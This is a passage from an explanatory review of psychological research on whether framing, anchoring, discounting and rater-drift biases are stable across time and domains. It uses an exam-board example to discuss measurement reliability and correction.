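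## Laboratory tests of whether framing and other biases are stable traits

The exam board can use Ana's bias in history to correct her judgments elsewhere only if that bias is at least partly a lasting habit. Psychologists have looked for such habits mainly by giving students and online volunteers questionnaires about hypothetical choices. Many of these studies concern *framing*, the effect of describing the same options in different words. Framing is a good test case because two wordings of one choice serve as an anchor.

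### Four questions about a measured bias

Suppose the board uses 20 pairs of questions to measure how sensitive Ana and the other examiners are to wording. It can estimate the test's internal reliability by comparing examiners' scores on its two halves, and it can repeat the test next year to see whether the bias persists. It can write new questions on another subject and see whether the same examiners are the most sensitive, which gives the cross-domain correlation. It can also check whether examiners who are sensitive to wording tend to have other biases, such as overconfidence.

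Borrowing depends on how strongly the same bias correlates across domains. A bias that is reliable and persistent in history essays may still be absent from lab reports. Correlations between different biases matter much less, because Ana's sensitivity to wording could carry over perfectly from essays to lab reports even if it were unrelated to her overconfidence. Much of the research is about links between different biases, and the low correlations it reports are easy to misread as evidence that no bias carries over.

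### Why one question can't score one person

The best-known framing question describes a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. In the gain wording, one program saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss wording, 400 people die for certain under one program, and under the other there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) reports that in the original study, 72% of the people who read the gain wording chose the certain program, while 78% of those who read the loss wording chose the gamble.

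Each person saw only one wording, so the experiment shows that wording affects choices but doesn't show whose. Someone who chose the certain program under the gain wording may have been responding to the wording or may just dislike gambles. If the loss wording never moves anyone from the gamble to the certain program, 22% of people would choose the certain program under both wordings, 28% would gamble under both, and 50% would switch. A third of the answers that fit the framing pattern would then come from people whom the wording didn't affect.

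This is an easy mistake to make. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, rounds both results to 75% and says that the remaining quarter of participants showed no framing effect. But the share choosing the certain program differed by 50 percentage points between the groups, and it would have differed by 75 if three quarters of people had switched with the wording and the rest had not.

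Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, sort bias tasks by what it takes to score one person. A single answer is enough for some biases, such as neglecting base rates, where certain answers are always wrong. Framing needs at least two answers from the same person. Researchers usually study some other biases, such as a preference for the status quo, by comparing groups, which gives no individual score.

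Researchers can measure framing bias by asking the same question in a gain wording and a loss wording. Suppose Ana rates her preference from 1 (definitely the safe option) to 6 (definitely the gamble). If she answers 4 under the loss wording and 3 under the gain wording, her framing score for that pair is the difference, 1. Her general liking for gambles affects both answers, so it cancels out. A passing change of mind could also produce a difference on one pair, so researchers average over several.

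In a paired test, people may recognize the repeated question and give the same answer to be consistent. Researchers put other tasks or a week's delay between the two versions to prevent this. Even so, Aczel and colleagues report that framing effects are consistently weaker when the same people see both wordings. A paired test may therefore underestimate how much wording affects someone who sees only one version, as people usually do outside the laboratory.

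The widely used *resistance to framing* scale, published by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff in 2007, has 14 pairs of questions. Its score is the average size of the gap between the two ratings in each pair, regardless of direction. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, argues for keeping the sign, since the theory behind framing predicts that people gamble more under the loss wording. The board would also need the sign to know which way to correct a judgment. Someone who picked ratings at random would have an average gap of 1.9 points on the unsigned scale, which looks like a strong bias, but a signed score of about zero.

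### How well paired wordings agree with each other

Psychologists usually measure internal reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items and how strongly they correlate. For *k* items with an average correlation of *c*, it is roughly

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,c}{1 + (k-1)\,c}$$

Berthet first tested 157 French psychology students on four pairs whose gain and loss versions were identical except for the framing. The average framing effect was only 0.22 points, and alpha was 0.15. A second test used eight pairs and 104 paid adults, and this time the story also differed between versions. One version might describe a driverless vehicle heading for a crowd and the other a train about to derail, with 120 lives at risk in both. The average effect rose to 0.94 points and alpha to 0.74.

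The extra pairs explain little of this improvement. By the formula, an alpha of 0.15 from four pairs implies an average correlation of 0.04 between pairs, and eight such pairs would have an alpha of only 0.26. Berthet attributes the low alpha to the students noticing the repeated questions and answering consistently, which hid their bias. That is plausible, but the people in the second test were also older and paid, so the new stories may not account for all of the improvement.

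The order of the questions could have inflated the 0.74. Everyone answered the gain versions at the start of the session and the loss versions at the end. If some people became more willing to gamble during the session, the change would look like a framing effect in all eight pairs. Giving half the participants the loss versions first would have revealed this.

The reliability of other framing tests varies just as much. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies, with 58,808 participants, that scored individuals on one or more of 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that used several items per bias, only 14 reported reliability. Most of the reported figures were above 0.70, a common standard, although researchers may be more likely to publish good figures than bad ones. Framing was one of the exceptions, with nine alphas that ranged from 0.17 to 0.85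 and had a median of 0.62. Both extremes came from tests with eight pairs, so a researcher can't assume that a framing test is reliable because a similar one was.

### A strong average effect with no reliable personal scores

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just considered. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, which is unrelated to the anchors used to separate bias from preference. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, asked 78 people to estimate 17 quantities, such as the weight of a male polar bear and the number of crewed moon landings. Before each estimate, they said whether the true value was above or below a suggested number, which was too high or too low by a factor of 1.8.

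The suggested numbers shifted estimates in the expected direction on 14 of the 17 questions. Weber and Röseler calculated the personal scores in four ways, but all four were almost entirely noise, with a reliability of zero for three and 0.15 for the fourth. The sample was large enough that they would probably have detected a score with a reliability of 0.5.

One reason may be that each person saw only one suggested number per question. A score based on the gap between the estimate and that number also depends on what the person would have guessed without it. Berthet avoided this by asking for an estimate first. Suppose someone guesses that 1,000 babies are born in France each day, then sees 1,800 and revises the guess to 1,200. They have moved a quarter of the way, so they score 0.25. With 12 questions, this method had a reliability of 0.68.

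That figure may be too high, though. Berthet discarded the answers in which people moved away from the suggested number or past it, about 13% of the total. Someone who forgot their first estimate and guessed again would sometimes move toward the suggested number by chance, and only those answers would be kept. The score may therefore partly measure inconsistency. Weber and Röseler similarly suspect that reliable anchoring scores reflect something other than anchoring, particularly when all the questions are about one kind of quantity. A test that asks only about the lengths of rivers, for example, may measure how well people know rivers.

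Low reliability can also mean that people hardly differ in the bias being measured. If everyone moved a quarter of the way toward any suggested number, the average effect would be strong, but all the differences between people's scores would be noise. Complete pooling would then be the right choice for the board. Berthet and de Gardelle point out that tasks designed to produce large average effects may measure individuals less reliably.

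### Persistence over time

The best evidence on whether biases persist comes from *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable* (Stango and Zinman, 2020), which measured 25 biases in 845 US adults in 2014 and again in 2017. The biases included overconfidence, loss aversion and a dislike of unknown odds, but not framing or anchoring.

On average, 73% of people kept the same classification, biased or unbiased, over the three years, but chance produces much of this consistency. If a bias affects 43% of people, the average here, 51% would keep their classification even if their answers in the two years were unrelated. For a bias that affects 89% of people, that figure rises to 80%. The correlation between people's ranks in the two years is a better measure of stability. It averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.02 to 0.59, compared with 0.48 to 0.81 for the same people's scores on cognitive tests.

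Stango and Zinman think measurement error hides most of the stability. To correct for it, they use each person's other biases. For example, they predict a person's 2017 dislike of unknown odds from that person's other 2017 biases and keep only the predicted part. Random error in the questions about unknown odds shouldn't be predictable from answers to different questions, so this step removes it. They then test how closely the predicted part tracks the person's 2014 score, and repeat this with the years reversed. The average correlation rises from 0.33 to about 0.80.

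If this is right, the original measurements had a reliability of about 0.41 (0.33/0.80), which is plausible for short survey tasks. The method assumes that errors are unrelated across biases and years. That assumption would fail for someone who rushed through the whole 2017 survey, but Stango and Zinman argue that such errors would probably make the corrected figure too low.

More seriously, the method can measure only the stability of what a bias shares with other biases. Suppose half of the true variation in a bias comes from differences in arithmetic skill, which affect many biases and never change, and the other half is peculiar to that bias and changes completely in three years. The true correlation over those three years would be 0.5, but the method would estimate it as 1. The part peculiar to each bias could be large. Demographics, cognitive skills, personality, patience and attitude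 to risk together explained only about 6% of the variation in a typical bias, adjusted for the number of predictors.

Another result fits poorly with the idea that the instability is mostly noise. Longer tasks and finer scales should reduce noise, yet the biases Stango and Zinman measured with them were no more stable than the others. They describe this analysis as exploratory. The true correlation over three years is probably between 0.33 and 0.80, and surely differs from bias to bias.

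For framing itself, Berthet and de Gardelle list two correlations between repeated tests, 0.58 for the 14-pair resistance scale and 0.45 for a later test with eight pairs. Dividing by the tests' internal reliabilities raises these to about 0.94 and 0.56. Some sensitivity to wording clearly persists, but people answered the same kind of question twice, so these figures don't show whether the sensitivity carries over to a new topic.

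*Decision-making competence* is a broader measure that combines resistance to framing with other skills, such as applying decision rules. *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence* reports that the measures held up well over 11 years in a study where people took a youth version of the test at 19, an adult version at 30, or both. This is evidence that the general skill lasts, but a combined score could stay stable even if sensitivity to framing changed.

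### The same bias in different questions

Psychologists often treat different questions that test for the same bias as interchangeable. To check this, Aczel and colleagues took three published versions of each of seven bias questions and divided them among three surveys. Each of 527 online workers took one survey. The results depended heavily on the version. On a question about sample size, 28% of people answered correctly in one survey, 17% in another and 82% in the third. The share who avoided the framing effect was 74%, 77% and 53%.

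No participant answered two versions of the same question, so the experiment can't show whether the people who erred on one would also have erred on another. A bias could double in strength between two questions and still affect the same people most. But the result is another reason not to assume that the average bias in one domain will be the same size in another.

To find out whether the same people are sensitive to different kinds of framing, researchers have to test each person on all of them. In *A New Look at Framing Effects* (2002), Levin, Gaeth and colleagues gave 102 people both wordings of three kinds of question, a week apart. The first kind was a choice between a safe option and a gamble. The second tested *attribute framing*, in which the wording describes a single feature, as when beef is either 80% lean or 20% fat. The third tested *goal framing*, which stresses either the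 benefits of doing something or the harm of not doing it. Levin and colleagues concluded that the three effects are independent.

In *Are all Framing Effects Created Equal?*, Thibodeau and Flusberg compared the framing of gambles with *metaphor framing*, which describes an issue with different metaphors. They found no relationship between people's scores on the two tasks in the United States or in India.

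Unreliable measurement could explain some of this independence. If two framing scores each had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.15, which would usually be too small to detect in a study of 102 people. Goal framing is especially hard to study because, according to Kühberger, its average effect in meta-analyses is very small.

But there is also good reason to expect different kinds of framing to be separate. Mandel and Kapler describe an experiment in which the usual effect appeared only among people who took the number in the certain option to mean "at least". For these readers, saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so preferring it is not a mistake. A habit of reading numbers this way could carry over from diseases to investments, but it would have no effect on how someone responds to a metaphor. The case for borrowing is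 therefore stronger when the source and target are worded in a similar form.

### Thinking style as a substitute for measurement

If a short questionnaire about thinking style could predict how sensitive a person is to wording, the board wouldn't need paired questions. The usual hypothesis is that people who enjoy careful thought rely less on first impressions, so framing affects them less.

Mandel and Kapler tested whether reasoning skill and thinking style predict susceptibility to framing. They asked 190 students and 316 online workers to imagine that a $600 investment had gone bad. Participants could keep $200 for certain or take a one-third chance of keeping all $600, with the options described as either gains or losses. They also solved trick arithmetic problems and answered questions about their confidence with numbers, open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking. None of these measures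 predicted whether someone made the choice that the wording favored. But each person saw only one wording, so their choice also depended on how much they like gambles, and this extra variation could have hidden a modest link.

In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, Wyszynski and Diederich (2023) collected far more data on each person. They analyzed the choices of 43 students who each completed 480 trials about diseases, with varying numbers of victims, odds and time limits. Of those trials, 384 tested framing, enough to estimate one student's framing effect with a standard error of about 0.2 in log-odds. The students gambled in 60% of the loss trials and 40% of the gain trials. A second experiment gave 80 trials each to 262 people online.

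Wyszynski and Diederich counted how often each person answered the two wordings of a problem differently. This count was unrelated to thinking style or attitude to risk in both experiments. But like the resistance scale, it includes random switching as well as framing, so someone who answered by tossing a coin would be counted as framed on about half of the pairs.

Wyszynski and Diederich also modeled how much more often people gambled under the loss wording, a measure that does take direction into account. Thinking style affected this gap only in the online experiment. Attitude to risk affected it in both experiments, and among the students the gap was wider for those who were more willing to take risks. This was true even of people who take risks only after careful analysis, whom the researchers had expected to be less sensitive to wording. Earlier studies of thinking style have had equally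 mixed results. The board would do better to measure Ana's sensitivity to wording directly.

### Whether different biases go together

Some psychologists believe that a general trait, a kind of rationality, underlies many biases. If this trait exists, the board could learn something about Ana's length bias from her other biases. In their first study, Aczel and colleagues had 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, take one of two surveys. Both surveys had one question on each of the same 13 biases. Alpha was 0.37 for one survey and 0.23 for the other, which implies average correlations between questions of only about 0.04 and 0.02.

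Aczel and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. The results suggested different traits in the two surveys, even though the surveys differed only in wording. Anchoring formed its own factor in one survey, which means it had little in common with the other biases, but it shared a factor with two of them in the other. In their later study of seven biases, framing formed its own factor in all three surveys, and again when Berthet tested eight biases in 157 students.

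Single questions are noisy, so these results might reflect the tests more than the people. In Berthet's student sample, no two biases had a correlation above 0.22. One of the pairs at 0.22 was outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and hindsight bias (misremembering one's earlier confidence once the answer is known). Their reliabilities were 0.57 and 0.45, and correcting for measurement error raises their correlation to a substantial 0.43.

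Better measurement doesn't always reveal such links. In the sample of 104 adults, the reliabilities were 0.74 for framing, 0.81 for overconfidence and 0.85 for outcome bias. Framing correlated 0.06 with overconfidence and −0.10 with outcome bias. Correcting for unreliability changes these only to 0.08 and −0.13. Given the sample size, framing's true correlation could be as high as about 0.3 with overconfidence and 0.1 with outcome bias, but a strong general trait seems unlikely.

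Berthet and de Gardelle describe a similar reversal in research on decision-making competence. The six tasks in the adult test had seemed to reflect one general ability, but the evidence for it disappeared when researchers added four more bias tasks and made sure the scores were reliable.

### Narrow habits or weak measurement

The low correlations in this literature have two main explanations. Biases may be narrow habits, tied to a topic or a type of question, or people may have broad, stable biases that the tests are too noisy to detect. Better tests would help the board only if the problem is noise.

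Weak measurement clearly explains some of the results. Berthet could hardly have raised the alpha for framing from 0.15 to 0.74 if people did not differ in how susceptible they are to it. Weak measurement probably also explains part of the instability that Stango and Zinman found. Narrow habits better explain why framing and overconfidence are unrelated when both tests are reliable. They may also explain why different kinds of framing seem independent, although the evidence for this is weaker. Neither explanation is needed for Weber and Röseler's anchoring scores if people are all about equally susceptible to anchoring.

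Research on attitudes to risk is a useful comparison because it has much more data. A dislike of risk is a preference, not a bias, but researchers measure it with similar tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of attitudes to risk. Some were *behavioral tasks*, such as choices between lotteries. Others were questions about how willing people are to take risks, or how often they do risky things such as smoking.

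The average reliability was 0.25 for behavioral tasks and 0.61 for questions about willingness. Across all measures, the average correlation between pairs was only 0.17. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main reason for the low correlations, because the measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in them. Whether two measures concerned the same domain, such as health or investment, explained 11%, and whether they were of the same type explained 7.5%.

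The 1% figure shows that reliability doesn't predict which pairs of measures agree best. It doesn't show how much noise lowers the correlations overall. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the answer depends on the type of measure:

| Measures compared | Average correlation | Corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Two behavioral tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two questions about willingness | 0.41 | 0.67 |
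| A behavioral task and a question about willingness | 0.1 or less | 0.26 or less |

Noise could therefore explain most of the disagreement between behavioral tasks, nearly all of which involve money. It can't explain why tasks and self-reports disagree, so the two probably measure different things. The corrected figures are approximate, since the correlations and reliabilities come from different sets of measures, and tasks from the same session may share errors.

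The comparison suggests that the board should measure a bias the same way in both subjects. Results are more likely to agree if it uses padded copies for both history and lab reports than if it uses padded copies in one subject and a questionnaire about marking habits in the other.

### Plausible correlations for framing

The most direct test would give the same people many paired wordings in two domains. Without such a test, the internal reliability of existing framing tests is a rough guide, because a single test often covers several topics. For example, Berthet's first four pairs were about an epidemic, a tax increase, the sale of an apartment and a case of food poisoning. If susceptibility to framing were entirely specific to each topic, the pairs would not correlate, and alpha would be close to zero.

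The average correlation between two pairs can be calculated from alpha. Each pair is noisy, so the correlation between the true biases must be higher. The last column below gives that higher correlation if half of the variation in people's scores on a single pair is noise. The alphas are from Berthet and de Gardelle's review.

| Pairs in the test | Alpha | Correlation between two pairs | Correlation between true biases |
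|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The low values may come from tests in which people noticed the repeated questions. The high values may be partly due to a shared format, mood changes during the session, or scoring rules that count inconsistency as bias. If single pairs are noisier than assumed, all the values in the last column should be higher. For framing of the same kind on different topics, a reasonable guess is a true correlation of 0.3 to 0.5, though anything from 0.1 to 0.7 would be unsurprising.

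The evidence suggests a correlation of 0 to 0.2 between people's susceptibility to different kinds of framing, such as gambles and metaphors. The best guess for the correlation between susceptibility to framing and unrelated biases, such as overconfidence, is close to zero.

These values are too low to justify applying a person's framing bias from one topic unchanged to another. With a reliability of 0.74, doing so beats subtracting the average bias only if the true correlation between topics is above 0.68. A partially pooled estimate could still help a little.

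A modest study could narrow the range. Suppose 200 people answered eight paired wordings in each of two domains, or 32 questions each, and both tests had a reliability of 0.74. If the true correlation were 0.4, the measured one would be about 0.30, and the 95% interval for the correlation corrected for unreliability would be roughly 0.23 to 0.57. Half the participants should see the loss wordings first, and the two domains should be tested on different days so that a passing mood doesn't look like a lasting bias.

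## Discounting across domains and drift during a rating session

Time can bias a judgment in two ways. People may give extra weight to an outcome because they can have it now. They may also judge differently at different times, as when an examiner marks the hundredth essay more harshly than the first. To apply an estimate of either bias to another domain, an analyst needs to know how much of the bias comes from the person and how much from the occasion or the kind of outcome.

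### Impatience and present bias

In *exponential discounting*, a reward loses the same percentage of its value with every month of delay. The *beta-delta model* adds *present bias*, a single extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. A reward of size *u* that arrives after *d* months is worth

$$V = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } d = 0 \\ \beta\,\delta^{d}\,u & \text{if } d > 0 \end{cases}$$

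Here δ is the share of value that survives each month, and a β of 1 means no present bias.

Suppose Ana has a δ of 0.99 and a β of 0.75. To her, £60 in a month is worth 0.75 × 0.99 × £60, or £44.55, so she takes £50 today. If both payments are delayed by a year, β reduces them equally and no longer affects the choice. The £60 then loses only 1% relative to the £50, so she prefers to wait. With a β of 0.94, she would wait in both cases.

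Impatience is not necessarily an error. Ana may doubt that the later payment will arrive, or she may need the money more this year than next. Present bias is a better target for correction because it makes her reverse her own choices.

If we side with her long-term view, a correction should remove β and keep δ. On a log scale of value, present bias adds −ln β to the immediate option, much as Ana's bias toward length adds *b* to the longer report. When β is 0.75, it adds 0.29.

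### Whether people discount money, health and food alike

Most studies give each person one score for how steeply they discount, often the *k* of the hyperbolic curve, instead of estimating β and δ separately. This score is fairly stable over time. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, which covers 30 publications, found an average correlation of 0.67 between repeated tests. The correlation was higher for money and for retests within a month.

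Odum, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Delay discounting of different outcomes*, reviewed 82 studies and concluded that steep discounting is partly a trait. They also reanalyzed data from 20 people with gambling problems, who had answered questions about money both at a betting facility and somewhere like a coffee shop. The gamblers discounted more steeply at the betting facility, but those who were steep discounters in one place tended to be steep in the other. Their scores in the two places correlated at 0.88, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.95 because the sample was so small.

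Changing the outcome matters much more than changing the place. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a review of health research, describes two early studies by the psychologist Gretchen Chapman. One, with Arthur Elstein, compared discounting of money, health and vacations. The other, from 1996, compared money with health after matching the outcomes for how much people valued them, to check whether the size of the rewards explained the low correlations.

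Two other studies compared money with another kind of reward. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* gave about 170 people questionnaires about hypothetical money and food. *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards* measured how often people chose a larger, later reward of money, followers or likes.

| Outcomes compared | Correlation across people |
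|---|---|
| Money and health, matched for value | 0.06 to 0.28 |
| Money, health and vacations (average of pairs) | 0.25 |
| Money and food | 0.26 |
| Money and followers | 0.35 |
| Money and likes | 0.45 |
| Followers and likes | 0.60 |

Measurement error lowers these figures. If every score had a reliability of 0.67, the true correlation would be 0.39 between money and food, 0.67 between money and likes, and 0.09 to 0.42 between money and health. Scores for outcomes other than money are probably less reliable than that, which would make the true correlations higher. But people who answer similar questionnaires in one sitting may give similar answers for reasons unrelated to discounting.

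With a reliability of 0.67, copying a person's score from one domain to another beats using the average only if the true correlation is above 0.75. None of the correlations with money is that high. Partial pooling would help a little. Knowing how someone discounts money would remove about 10% of the variance in how people discount food, and about 30% of the variance in how they discount likes.

Discounting in two domains seems to correlate slightly more when the outcomes are similar. In Chapman's study, discounting of illness was more closely related to discounting of financial losses than of gains, and the reverse was true for health improvements. But these differences were marginal, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

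Average discounting also differs between domains. Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer (2024), in *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, report that people consistently discount food, drugs and sex more steeply than money. Odum and colleagues describe the same pattern for alcohol among people who had never had a drinking problem, so addiction can't be the whole explanation. Steeper discounting could be partly reasonable, because food spoils and people get full, whereas money keeps its value and people rarely have too much of it. Some people don't discount health outcomes at all, or would rather have a bad one sooner, and a correction based on money would change their judgments in the wrong direction.

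### From questionnaires to decisions

*Measuring time and risk preferences*, a study from the Dutch research network Netspar, found that individual discount rates were reliable and remarkably stable. The rates correlated well with people's reports of their financial decisions, but hardly at all with their decisions in other important areas of life.

This is a harder test than comparing two discounting scores, because whether someone exercises, for example, also depends on their health, free time and enjoyment of sport. A low correlation suggests that a person's discount rate for money poorly predicts their choices elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they discount health and money differently.

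The study of money and food supports the same conclusion. Some participants also played a virtual foraging game in which they actually had to wait for videos or candy. Among the 60 or so who played both versions, the share of rewards earned in one correlated at 0.45 with the share earned in the other. Neither questionnaire predicted how long people would wait in the game, even though one was about food.

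Differences between groups can be clearer. According to *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking*, smokers discounted money, food and entertainment more steeply than non-smokers did. This helps predict a group's average, but is much less useful for correcting one smoker's choices. Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023) found that experts tend to overestimate how well time preference predicts behavior, though their estimates were otherwise reasonable.

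### Why present bias is harder to borrow

The correlations above don't show that present bias carries over, because a single discounting score combines it with ordinary impatience. Suppose two people both consider £75 now as good as £100 in a month. One has a β of 0.75 and a δ of 1, and the other has a β of 1 and a δ of 0.75, so they get the same score. If we delay both payments by another month, the first person will no longer accept less than £100 to be paid earlier, but the second will still accept £75. A study can't distinguish these two people unless it includes questions in which both payments are delayed.

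*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies that estimated β. The average β was 0.94 for money, after a correction for selective reporting, and 0.75 for other rewards, such as things people consume. Present bias for real effort fell between the two. Measured as −ln β, the average bias is 0.06 for money and 0.29 for other rewards, so copying the average from money would remove less than a quarter of the bias in choices about other rewards.

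These averages don't show whether the people with the strongest present bias for money also have the strongest bias for food or effort. Finding out would be difficult, because a personal β is a comparison of two noisy measurements, one involving an immediate reward and one involving only future rewards. If each has reliability *L* and they correlate at *c*, the reliability of the difference between them is

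$$\frac{L - c}{1 - c}$$

assuming that they vary equally and have unrelated errors. With an *L* of 0.67 and a *c* of 0.5, the result is only 0.34. At that reliability, copying a person's present bias is worse than using the average even if the true bias carries over perfectly.

So the evidence for transfer is mainly about a person's general discount rate, which may be a legitimate preference that an analyst should leave alone. For present bias, the analyst would do better to start from the average β for the kind of reward in question than from the person's own β for money.

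### How a rater changes during a session

Now suppose Ana marks 100 history essays in one afternoon. She may gradually become harsher or more lenient. She may also get worse at telling good essays from bad ones as she tires, or better as she warms up. The previous essay may also affect her marks. After a brilliant essay, she may give a mediocre one a lower mark than she otherwise would, or a higher mark, closer to the brilliant one's.

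If *v* is how good Ana would normally consider an essay, compared with the average, a simple model of her mark for the essay in position *t* is

$$\text{mark}_t = \text{constant} + v_t - s_t - \rho\,v_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

Here *s* is her severity, and ρ is the effect of the previous essay. A positive ρ means contrast, and a negative ρ means a pull toward the previous essay. These two effects have a direction, so the exam board can subtract them. Tiredness that just makes Ana less consistent adds noise, and the board can only give the affected marks less weight.

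A change in Ana's severity can affect which of two lab reports she ranks higher, whereas constant severity does not. If she becomes three marks harsher between two equally good reports, she gives the second three marks fewer.

### Why random order reveals drift

The board can measure drift without knowing how good any essay is or what Ana values in an essay. It only has to shuffle the essays. The second half of the pile is then as good as the first on average, and the previous essays are equally good too. The expected difference in marks is therefore

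$$E[\text{second half}] - E[\text{first half}] = -(\bar{s}_2 - \bar{s}_1)$$

where the terms on the right are her average severity in each half. Suppose Ana's marks average 62 in the first half and 57 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10 within each. With 50 essays in each half, the standard error of the difference is 2, so she has become between about 1 and 9 marks harsher. If the essays had come sorted by school, the same drop might only have meant that the later schools' pupils wrote worse essays.

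Random order lets the board estimate changes in Ana's severity, but not its overall level. She may have been too lenient at the start or too harsh at the end, and the board can't tell which from the marks. To compare essays fairly, it can convert all the marks to one standard, such as the one she used in the first half.

Shuffling also helps reveal how the previous essay affects a mark. The board can check whether Ana marks lower after essays that other examiners rated highly. It shouldn't use her own previous mark, because a lenient spell would raise both marks and make it look as if the first had pulled the second toward it. In a short session, it should also allow for the quality of the current essay, because after a very good essay is taken from a small pile, the remaining ones are slightly worse on average.

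### Severity over four days

Testing specialists often use the *many-facet Rasch model*, in which the log-odds of one score over the next lower one depend on the writer's ability, the rater's severity and the difficulty of that step. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets severity change from day to day. Each day's severity equals the previous day's plus a random change, and the typical size of these changes differs between raters. This is partial pooling over time, since each day's estimate also uses ratings from the days around it.

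In simulations, linking the days reduced the average error in estimated severity from 0.244 to 0.165 when every rater marked every essay, and from 0.401 to 0.277 when only two raters marked each essay. The gain was greater with less data, as with other kinds of partial pooling.

Uto then had ten raters mark 134 student essays over four days, in a different random order for each rater. Five more raters followed instructions to mark in a particular way, such as becoming harsher every day. The estimates below are on a scale where writers' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1, and higher numbers mean harsher marking.

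| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Typical daily step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 3 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Rater 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| Rater 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Rater 11, told to become harsher | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The model detected the change that Rater 11 made on purpose, which suggests that it can find real drift. Most of the ten ordinary raters were stable, like Rater 3. The others changed in different ways. Rater 6 became more lenient, two raters became harsher after the first day, and Rater 4 alternated between the two. Subtracting one average drift curve from everyone's marks would have made some marks less accurate.

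### Ten odors in a row

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, study changes within a single sequence of ratings. Their model gives each rater a separate ρ and includes a curve for *discrimination*, which is how strongly ratings respond to real differences between items.

They applied it to ratings that 100 people made at home. Each person smelled ten odors from a set of 58, in one of several partly randomized orders. The researchers combined ratings of how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each odor was into one measure of attractiveness.

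Discrimination rose from 0.86 for the first odor to about 1.10 for the eighth and ninth, then fell slightly to 1.05 for the tenth. A difference between two odors that would normally shift the log-odds by 1 therefore shifted them by 0.86 at the start and about 1.10 near the end. In a choice between two neighboring scores, this raises a probability from 70% to 75%. People seem to have warmed up rather than tired, but ten odors may be too few to tire anyone.

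The effect of the previous odor was much less certain. For some people the estimate of ρ was above 1 or below −1, which would be a strong effect, but even their 95% intervals included zero. Ten odors per person are too few to measure it well. Mignemi and colleagues also analyzed the marks that five examiners gave 30 dental students, and all five intervals for ρ included zero. That dataset didn't record the marking order, so they had to assume it matched the order of students in the file.

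Including these sequence effects improved the model's predictions only slightly. On a standard measure of predictive error, the odor model scored 9,646 with the effects and 9,660 without. An older model, which also left out people's particular reactions to individual odors, scored about 11,160. These reactions may well be matters of taste that nobody should correct.

Modeling the sequence can still be worthwhile, because it adds little error when there is no sequence effect. In one pair of simulations with five raters, it reduced the error in estimated quality from 0.885 to 0.751 when the raters' behavior changed over the sequence, and raised it from 0.709 to 0.744 when their behavior stayed the same.

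### Whether a person's drift repeats

The board can use the drift in Ana's history marking to correct her lab report marks only if her drift follows a similar course each time. Neither study tests this. Mignemi and colleagues estimate one discrimination curve for everybody, and say that estimating personal curves as well would take many more ratings. Uto's raters completed the task only once.

In Uto's model, severity changes in random steps, so past drift doesn't predict the direction of future drift, and the best forecast of tomorrow's severity is today's. The size of past drift does show how quickly an estimate of severity goes out of date. Under the model, after four more days, Rater 3's severity would typically have moved by about 0.22 and Rater 4's by about 0.74. The ten ordinary raters' severities on the first day had a standard deviation of only about 0.42. An old estimate would therefore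 still be useful for Rater 3, but the average rater's severity would be a better guide to Rater 4's. This comparison is tentative because each rater's typical step comes from only three daily changes.

The board could test whether drift repeats by having examiners mark two shuffled piles on different days and comparing their drift in each. But with 100 essays in each pile, the standard error of one examiner's drift would be about 2 marks, as in Ana's case. If the examiners' true drifts had a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, the reliability would be 0.36, so the measured drifts would correlate at only 0.36 even if every examiner's true drift repeated exactly. Subtracting other examiners' average mark for each essay would remove much of the variation in quality. If this halved the spread of marks, the reliability would rise to 0.69.

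A test across subjects would also have to find out what makes examiners drift. If Ana gets harsher with every hour of work, the board should line up her two sessions by time, but if she gets harsher with every script she reads, it should line them up by the number of scripts read. The two methods could give quite different corrections for lab reports, which may take her half as long to mark as essays.

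### Drift that many raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider changes that affect many annotators at once. They predict that people who rate AI answers under sustained strain will increasingly favor answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and leave practical advice until later. This is one of five predictions they make, and they have no data for any of them. There is evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, who do related work, but much less evidence about people who compare AI answers.

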